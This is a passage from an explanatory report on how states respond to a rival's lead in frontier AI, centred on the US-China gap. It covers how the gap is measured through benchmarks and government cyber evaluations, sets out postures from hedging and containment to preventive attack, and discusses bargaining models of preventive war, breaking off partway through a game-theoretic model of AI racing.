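# How states respond to a rival's lead in frontier AI

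## What is a frontier AI capability gap, and what can a state do about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, help with research and do many other kinds of tasks. The term includes models that their developers have built but not released. A capability gap is the difference between what two states' best AI systems can do. Analysts often express it as the number of months by which one side trails the other. Most discussion concerns the United States, which usually leads, and China, which usually comes second.

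Governments care about the gap because frontier AI systems have military, intelligence and economic uses. A state that has fallen behind must decide whether to live with its rival's lead, insure itself against it, bargain over it or try to hold the rival back. A leading state whose advantage is shrinking faces much the same decision. A state's posture is its overall approach to its rival's AI progress. Some postures can be seen in actual policies, such as the American restrictions on selling chips to China, but the evidence on what states would do about AI far stronger than today's consists mostly of models, exercises and argument.

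### Who builds it, and whose capability is it?

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies and one to universities working alone. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. These counts show where the industry is, but they are weak evidence of who is ahead, because "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, and its reasons for including one can include historical interest and citations.

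Most AI funding is also private, at least in America. Stanford HAI estimated that the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, while US private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Private investment in China that year was $12.4 billion. That figure understates the Chinese effort because state-backed investment funds, known as guidance funds, have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's account of the same report.

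*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, gives three reasons why Beijing would treat an OpenAI model as an American capability, or Washington would treat an Alibaba model as a Chinese one. First, a government can buy what the firms make. The Pentagon has already awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, a government can form closer ties with the firms later if their work becomes important enough. Third, rivals may believe in close ties that do not exist. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. The third reason may matter most for predicting what a rival will do, since a government acts on what it believes.

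In China, the government encourages the armed forces and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian companies under a policy it calls military-civil fusion, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports one sign of this cooperation: private companies, rather than state-owned ones, have won most of the military's contracts for tools built on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI firm.

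A state has only partial control over the AI capability its companies develop. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller points out that if an American company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use it. AGI means AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of important tasks. Models also cross borders. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast discussion, the China technology specialist Kyle Chan observed that many American developers like Chinese models and many Chinese developers like Anthropic's Claude, whatever their governments might prefer. A firm's lead becomes its state's lead to the extent that the state can obtain and use the models and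 keep its rival from doing the same.

### Models, compute, adoption and military use

The most publicized gap is between models. Among public models, it looked small in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one that March. But a state can match its rival on models and still be far behind, or ahead, on other things that matter as much.

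One is compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American firms had roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. Compute limits how large a model a company can train and how many requests it can serve, so two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how much work they get out of them. The American advantage has weak points. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Data centres also need electricity, and David Edelman, a former White House official who took part in the Brookings discussion with Chan, thinks China has more spare capacity in its grid and more new supply on the way.

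Adoption also matters. Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They take the technology very seriously, but mainly as something to put into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, while the American companies compete to reach AGI first. Edelman added that a model with perfect test scores does little for a country if it stays in a lab or costs too much to use. Companies have told him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese models but will do it anyway, because the models cost 5% as much as American ones and the work is not very demanding.

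Military use is a separate gap, because armed forces can fail to adopt what their own country's firms produce. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, complain that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, and they see military-civil fusion as a structural advantage for China. They count five races, three of which correspond to the gaps in models, adoption and military use. The fourth is over whose chips, data centres and standards the rest of the world builds on, and the fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid. They judged that the United States had a narrow lead in the first race, over models, and a much shakier position in the others.

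The right response depends on which gap a government faces. Restricting a rival's access to chips can limit its compute and therefore its models, but it doesn't help a defence ministry that takes years to buy software.

### The postures

The baseline response is acquiescence, in which the state accepts that its rival is ahead and takes no serious step to change that. Most countries acquiesce by default, since they buy frontier AI from foreign companies and cannot stop anyone from developing it. A great power could also choose to acquiesce. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content as a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first because it expects China to make better use of it, and relying on spies to collect the results in the meantime.

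Hedging means maintaining the capabilities a state would need if a rival's lead proved dangerous, without yet treating the rival as an enemy it must stop. China's chip programme is the largest example. Chan described it to Brookings as an attempt, perhaps without precedent, to reproduce inside one country a supply chain that now runs through the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, from lithography machines and specialist chemicals to design software. He doubts that Huawei's chips will ever match Nvidia's one for one, but China may not need them to if it can link enough of them together and get more out of each. Weaker states have cheaper hedges. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry that Washington might cut off companies that had come to depend on American models. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, remove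 that danger, but many of the good ones are Chinese and raise their own security concerns.

Engagement means trying to influence the rival through talks, agreements, trade or reassurance. Kahl and Mitre propose that Washington and Beijing start by sharing information about AI incidents and good practice in safety and control, while competing hard on everything else. Edelman wants military talks modelled on those of the Cold War. He worries about an accident, such as a downed plane involving an air-defence system that uses some AI, where nobody can explain what happened and the two governments have less time than before to resolve it. Neither proposal would require either country to slow its AI development. Both countries would have to concede far more under an agreement to limit the training of new models.

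Containment slows or limits the rival's capabilities by denying it chips, models, knowledge or partners. American export controls on advanced AI chips are the obvious example. Chan thinks the controls hold Chinese labs back in the short run, but in the longer run have given China a strong reason to build its own supply. On this view, American containment is one cause of Chinese hedging.

Preventive attack is the use of force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop a rival becoming stronger later. Mueller lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who work on them, and means ranging from missiles to subtle sabotage and assassination. The best-known argument about preventive attack in AI is that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states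 would threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

They describe this sabotage as pre-emptive, which is different from preventive. A state attacks pre-emptively when an enemy attack seems imminent and it wants to strike first. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. A preventive attack, such as Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear reactor Osirak, is made by a state that expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. International law is much more permissive of pre-emption, because the traditional test for striking in self-defence is that the enemy's attack is imminent. Some lawyers would extend the test to a state about to lose its last chance of averting a threat, but that view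 is not generally accepted. Training a model is not in itself an attack, so bombing the data centre where it happens would nearly always be preventive, however urgent it seemed to the government ordering it.

The postures can overlap. Stealing a rival's model is hostile, but if the thief only wants to keep up, the theft is closer to hedging than to sabotage. Asking whose capability a measure changes helps to tell the postures apart. Hedging builds up the state's own capability. Containment and preventive attack both reduce the rival's, containment by withholding resources and preventive attack by damaging them. Engagement can leave both sides' capabilities unchanged and influence how they use them.

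### Mixed postures, and the leader's side of the choice

In practice, governments combine these, and American proposals for dealing with China did so long before AI was a concern. Khalilzad, Shulsky and colleagues (1999), in *The United States and a Rising China*, recommended a policy they called "congagement". The United States would keep drawing China into the international system, prepare for the possibility that China would challenge that system, and try to convince its leaders that a challenge would be very risky. Engagement alone, as The American Conservative's *‘Congage’ China* pointed out, might help China grow into a more threatening adversary. Khalilzad (2017), in *The Case for Congagement with China*, added that the mix should depend on China's behaviour, with more engagement if it cooperated and a shift towards containment if it was belligerent over Taiwan or the South China Sea.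 Kahl and Mitre's advice on AI similarly combines strict export controls, a domestic programme to put AI into industry and the armed forces, and narrow cooperation with Beijing on safety.

Most of that advice is for the country in the lead. A leader can contain its rivals, as Washington does with chips. It can also attack them. Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might strike others to preserve its advantage. Or it can try to make its lead less frightening, which Patell and Guest call restraint. The United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They argue that this serves American self-interest, since a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even for the winner. They also cite the Cold War as a precedent, because Washington at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than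 for the ability to win a nuclear war.

Restraint addresses the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position indefinitely. Specialists disagree about whether AI could give any state such a lead, but a government that merely suspects this is possible may consider measures it would otherwise rule out.

### The rival AI deployment problem

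An early list of a state's options starts from that kind of suspicion. In the "rival AI deployment problem", an actor has highly convincing evidence that a rival will probably (with a likelihood above 75%) be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears for its own interests or values. The actor has three possible responses.

A state can accept its rival's lead. This avoids a fight, but the rival then deploys frontier AI alone, perhaps carelessly or for purposes that others would hate. Great powers seldom accept this, though there are precedents. The Soviet Union dissolved without a major war, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only America had the atomic bomb.

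A state can seek an agreement before deployment. Under the proposed bargain, nobody would deploy a system until they could prove that it would do what its makers intend, and the major states would settle in advance which uses are acceptable. Medical research would be easy to agree on, and fundamental physics harder, because it might lead to new weapons. Each side would have to check on the other by counting chips, inspecting data centres and keeping track of specialists. The weakest point of this option is that it is unclear whether an agreement could bind a state that was about to become much stronger.

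A state can also threaten coercion, starting with sanctions on finance, trade or access to cloud computing. It can then escalate to secret operations to steal the system, corrupt its training data or damage its power supply, and finally to the threat of military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme faced all of these. It was sanctioned, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked part of its uranium-enrichment equipment, and Israel threatened to bomb it, which Israel and the United States did in June 2025. Sanctions and sabotage tend to delay a determined state more than they stop it, and when one step achieves too little, the coercing state is more tempted to take the next. On this reasoning, an agreement is the least bad of the three options.

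Hedging hardly figures on the list, except as a reason to keep some capability in reserve for bargaining or as a fallback. This follows from four assumptions: advanced AI arrives as a single system and in a sudden jump; states, not companies, control it; at least one state feels threatened; and that state knows with high confidence how far its rival has got. The first two are deliberate simplifications, meant to make the dilemma sharper. The last matters most to the argument, and states have misjudged rivals' weapons programmes before. The speed of the Soviet atomic bomb surprised Washington, and Western intelligence missed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States also overestimated Nazi Germany's progress towards a bomb and, later, the Soviet missile force. An AI project may be easier to hide than any of these, because it can run in data centres that also handle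 a lot of ordinary business.

Unlike the state in the problem, a state without that knowledge may not know whether it faces a threat at all, let alone one with a two-year deadline. To negotiate limits, it needs something it can verify. To attack, it needs a target and some idea of how long it can safely wait. It can start hedging without any of these, but hedging costs money every year, and the rival may mistake it for an attempt to get ahead.

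## How far apart are the United States and China, and how can anyone tell?

A government choosing between these postures first needs to know how far ahead or behind it is, and the published estimates disagree. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reported two from the same month. Stanford HAI put the gap at 2.7%, while Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a House committee that China was about seven months behind.

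Research groups and testing firms usually combine benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score. The firm Artificial Analysis ranks models this way, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* summarised its standings in late November 2026. Epoch AI also calculates how much earlier an American model reached each Chinese model's score. Two government bodies run their own tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NDTV reported a study of open-weight models by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives another percentage.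 Officials and former officials seldom explain how they reached their estimates. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave his estimate in the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

| Whose estimate | Date | What it compares | American lead |
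|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Best models on one leaderboard | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Model performance | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance of top models | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Best models on its index | 65 points to 47, or 28% |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Dates of reaching the same index score | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
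| CAISI | After April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | Overall lead | 6 to 9 months |
| Chris McGuire | July 2026 | Overall lead | 6 to 8 months |

Some claims fall well outside this range. President Trump said in September 2026 that America was at least a year ahead. That July, Chow (2026) had written in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

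The estimates also differ on whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The Decoder took CAISI's result as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground, but AISI found that they were catching up from the lag of six to ten months it had estimated for most of 2025.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

New models from Alibaba and Moonshot AI prompted most of the talk of a gap measured in weeks. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights publicly eleven days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, but the company's own test results fell slightly short of that claim. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 published benchmarks and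 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. A rank shows how many models are ahead but not by how much, and one company can take several places with versions of the same model.

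A model's score can change without any progress in the model. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it appeared in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* listed it fourth, with 55 points, but by late November its score had fallen to 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the new ones.

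The best independent check on K3 came a week after its release, when CAISI and AISI tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks. ExploitBench, one of the two main tests in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and gets credit for partial progress. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks the month before, scored 24%. But K3 never completed the final step, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The best American models did that for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

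The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

This is strong evidence against Moonshot's claim on hacking, but it doesn't show how K3 compares at other work. The evaluators called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, whereas K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal choosing between the public versions might therefore find a smaller gap than the evaluators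 measured.

The joint assessment does not estimate the gap in months. McGuire told CFR that the assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber, but that figure is his own reading, perhaps taken from the assessment's chart of American and Chinese scores over time.

### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) first appeared. At that rate, a 10-point gap equals about 8.6 months of progress.

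In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, the best American model was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and the best Chinese one was K3 at 157.3. That gap of just over 5 points is equivalent to 4.4 months at 14 points a year, or 3.2% of Fable 5's score. The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Epoch subtracted 100 points from every score, the lead would rise to 8% without either model changing. This may partly explain why Stanford reported 2.7% in March while Bloomberg Intelligence's average for the year to June was 10% to 15%.

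A safer method is to look up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's level on 5 March, a little over four months before K3 came out, so in this case the two methods agree. The gap also depends on the date it is measured. By 1 September no better Chinese model had appeared on the index, so the gap had grown to about six months.

These figures are very uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. At the bottom of that range, K3 would have been seven months behind at its release, and at the top, less than three. The choice of Chinese model can change the estimated gap just as much. By Epoch's scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight and a half months behind when it came out in April, close to CAISI's estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was only five months behind.

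Converting points into months gives the wrong answer when the pace of progress changes. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That is about 6 points above Epoch's trend line and near the top of the range Epoch had allowed for. It is also 16.7 points above K3, which converts to more than 14 months at the usual pace, but American models had passed K3's level only eight months earlier, in March. The best American score had risen by 11.5 points in five months, about twice the usual pace, so each point represented about half as much time. In a slowdown, each point would represent more time. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the summer's 5-point gap would have meant ten months.

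A similar mismatch appears in Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. In 2026 the open models have trailed by 8 points and by four months on average, but at the long-run pace 8 points should correspond to nearly seven months.

These November figures probably overstate the American lead somewhat, because they compare Fable 5.2 with a Chinese model from July. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Epoch's September data.

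"Eight months behind" measures the time since American models were at K3's level, which can differ from the time China needs to reach the current American level. From DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, a Chinese model would reach 174 around the end of 2027, about thirteen months after Fable 5.2 did.

### What public scores miss

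Epoch dates models by their public release, so it can't account for models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are one writer's personal estimate, and a rival government would need good intelligence to make a much better one.

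Companies can also tune their models to the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice across much of the industry and says many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they lag. The resulting scores are genuine but may not carry over to work that no benchmark covers. According to Interconnects, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, is probably strong at a narrower range of tasks than Claude Fable or GPT Sol. Private tests help because developers can't prepare for them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report had suggested.

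Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. K3 is free to download but far too big for an ordinary computer. It needs specialised data-centre chips, almost all of which come from American firms. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (small chunks of text) to use it, more than some versions of the American flagship models cost. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. The spending plans in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) suggest that this gap may persist. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

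Public scores hardly measure military use. The joint cyber assessment comes closest, but its simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Armed forces may not need frontier models anyway. Mahmood told the House committee that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons systems that used Chinese AI technology.

### Is China running the same race?

Some specialists think that focusing on the best model misses most of what China is trying to do. Chan told Congress that America would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered. But he argued that Chinese policymakers and most of the Chinese industry care more about competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

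Efficiency matters to Chinese labs because they are short of chips. Many of their models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and some store numbers at lower precision, which saves memory. American labs use these methods too, but Chan considers them much more central to Chinese research.

China is arguably ahead in adoption among developers who want open-weight models. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on the site derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong describes a feedback loop in which low prices attract users, widespread use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. This adoption has earned little money so far. China's six leading AI companies together make about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic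 do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

China is also strong in robotics, where its manufacturers can build on existing supply chains for electric cars, phones and batteries. One company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The United States still leads in self-driving cars and has some of the best AI models for robots, but Chan thinks American companies may struggle to manufacture at the same scale.

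Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* disputes the claim that China's electricity supply, returning researchers and data show it is about to catch up at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips. Well-known researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The supposed advantage in data looks weak too. Labs in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet, and more of the recent gains come from specialised training data, which is a young industry in China.

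Chan and Qian can both be right, because China could do very well in robotics and adoption while its best models stayed half a year or more behind American ones. How much that lag should reassure Washington depends on what it is worried about. A government worried about exports and factories should watch adoption closely, while one worried that AI will soon speed up AI research should pay more attention to the best models and the compute behind them.

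China has not necessarily chosen to leave the frontier to the Americans, though. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Chan attributes China's different emphasis partly to its shortage of chips and capital. With more of both, its labs might compete much harder for first place.

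## When does it pay a state to act now rather than wait?

When a state that is six months behind decides whether to act, whether the gap is growing or shrinking can matter more than its size. Political scientists have long studied power shifts, which are changes over time in what each side could win by fighting. They mostly had armies, territory and economic growth in mind, but a state that expects AI to make its rival much stronger faces the same choice between acting now and waiting.

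### Why a deal can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both do better by dividing what they would fight over in line with the expected result. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

One reason states fight rather than bargain is private information. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies, but it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a powerful unreleased AI system could have the same trouble proving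 its strength.

The other answer is the commitment problem. Both states want to avoid a war, so a rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its declining rival would like to accept. But nothing can hold the rising state to that promise once it is stronger and may no longer want to keep it. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

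This can happen even if the two governments understand each other perfectly and neither is especially greedy. The declining state fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime and, as Fearon stresses, need not expect its rival to attack. On his account, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining enough control over oil to have great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, and not because it expected an Iraqi invasion of America.

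### A worked example

Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 per period, such as control of a trade route. Each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole stream is worth 10 today. One state is declining. It would win a war now with probability p1 and a war next period with probability p2. The winner takes everything from then on, and fighting itself leaves the declining state worse off by c.

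Fighting now is worth 10 × p1 − c, where p1 is the state's chance of winning now (0.5 in every row of the table). If the state waits, the best outcome this period is that the rising state gives it the whole stake to avoid a fight, which is worth 1. Next period it must either concede, which is worth v, or fight at worse odds, p2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (the larger of v and 10 × p2 − c).

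| Chance of winning later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | Value of conceding later (v) | Fight now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fight |
| 0.45 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3.25 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 6 | −10 | −1 | −3.5 | Fight |

In the first row, the rising state can't offer enough to prevent a war. It can hand over this period's whole stake, but that is only a tenth of the total, and the declining state can't rely on its promises about the rest. In the second row, the declining state would still have a decent chance in a later war, which limits what its rival can demand. In the third row, war would be so damaging that the declining state would rather lose the whole stake than fight.

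The last row differs from the third only in what happens to a state that concedes. If conceding means destruction, the state chooses a war that leaves it worse off than losing the stake would, because waiting is even worse. The damage from war would have to exceed 13 before the state preferred to wait, and nuclear retaliation might well do that much damage.

Fearon's condition for war is δr₂ − r₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the discount factor, c is the cost of war, and r₁ and r₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later. The formula applies only while the declining state would rather fight later than give up everything. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a war cost of 2, the declining state fights if its chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to below about 42%.

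The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the state's chance of winning instead fell by seven percentage points a period until it reached 10%, the state would never fight, because at each step the rising state could offer enough to make up for the next small loss.

The example assumes that both governments know the odds and see the shift coming, but a state that arms in secret can leave its rival uncertain. It also assumes that war settles the dispute for good. An attack on data centres might only delay a rival's AI programme, which would make fighting less attractive than it appears in the table.

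The rising state also makes all the offers, so it leaves its rival with as little as possible. If the declining state made the offers, it could keep the value of the losses the rising state would avoid by not fighting. In the first row, waiting would then be better as long as the rising state's losses from a later war were more than about 1.2.

### When force looks cheaper than peace

Powell (2006) generalized the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Each side can secure some minimum by force. A rising state can credibly promise its rival everything available today, plus whatever is left in future after it takes its own, larger minimum. If the rival can secure more than that by fighting now, no deal will hold. War therefore breaks out when power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

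In Powell's model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake. For very patient states, war is certain if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough, unless the declining state fears something worse than losing the stake. The 25-point threshold is much higher than the one in the worked example because Powell lets the declining state make the offers.

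Sometimes a concession itself shifts power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded. Advanced chips are a similar concession because they strengthen the state that receives them. A leading state might be willing to trade chips for a settlement but fear that the deal would leave it too weak to enforce the terms.

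Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer a war that could end the expense. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter an attack, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. He never started such a war, but his worry applies to hedging in AI, because a state that must match every advance its rival makes has no obvious date when it can stop spending.

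A rising state can reduce its rivals' incentive to act now by limiting its own strength. Fearon notes that European great powers that gained territory were expected to let the others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A state with a growing lead in AI would have a similar reason to share or limit its advantage, if it could make its restraint credible.

### Why states usually wait

The First World War is the standard historical case. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia could have pressed its interests in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, without attacking either country. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but everyone knew they would have little reason to keep the promise once Russia was stronger.

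Yet the theory can't explain the war by itself. At the start of the July 1914 crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that their fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

The evidence is mixed on how common preventive wars are. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe economic shifts large and fast enough to cause such wars as "exceedingly rare". If so, AI would have to change the balance of power much faster than ordinary economic growth does for the theory to predict war.

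In *Over the Horizon* (2017), Edelstein offers another explanation for the lack of preventive wars. He studied four rising powers: Germany in the late nineteenth century, the United States around 1900, Germany between the world wars and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. Declining and rising powers cooperated more often, he thinks, than most people would expect, especially early on. In an interview for Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), he said that existing research had no good explanation for this.

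Edelstein argues that leaders put off confronting a rising power because doing so requires large sacrifices now, while the threat lies in the future and may never materialise. Trade with the rising power is also profitable now. A rising power that takes a long view has its own reason to cooperate, since it will be better placed to press its claims later.

In the 1920s, Britain was preoccupied with its economy and paid little attention to the threat Germany might eventually pose. Germany had to decide whether to reclaim its interests at once or wait. Edelstein attributes their surprising cooperation to how each state chose between acting now and waiting.

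Edelstein applies the same reasoning to America and China. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States concentrated on terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, while China patiently built its strength. American forces prepared for a more aggressive China, but trade between the two countries helped pay for the Chinese military. Edelstein wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, that both governments had changed their outlook by 2018. The United States had fewer urgent threats to distract it, and China was acting more assertively in the South China Sea. He expected the competition to last.

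In the first row of the worked example, the state has a discount factor of 0.9 and fights because it cares a lot about the future. If its discount factor were below about 0.83, it would wait, because its smaller stake in the future would no longer justify the losses from war.

Uncertainty about the rising state's intentions has a similar effect. If the rising state might either take everything next period or leave the declining state with half the stake from then on, the declining state would wait unless it thought the chance of losing everything was above about 56%.

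Fearon would object that intentions offer little protection, because even a moderate government tends to use the bargaining power it has. Edelstein's history doesn't refute this, because it shows that leaders often wait, which may be a mistake. He acknowledges that declining powers sometimes regret having given a rival time to grow. His argument also depends on the threat being distant. Leaders who believed a rival could gain a decisive lead in AI within two years would find it much harder to leave the problem to their successors.

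### Racing and sabotage in models of AI competition

In the models so far, a state can fight, concede, try to keep up with its rival, or agree with it that both should slow down. Three recent works use game theory to study these choices in a race to build more powerful AI, and reach quite different conclusions.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a steady pace and racing, which means putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a benefit B from adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either races, both suffer a loss R, which represents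 dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers.

A country gains by racing alone if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > R. For example, if A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, it gains when R is less than 1.8. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of risk.

| What the countries do | Payoff if R = 1 | Payoff if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
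| It races alone | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Both race | 6 | 4 |
| It holds back alone | 4.2 | 2.2 |

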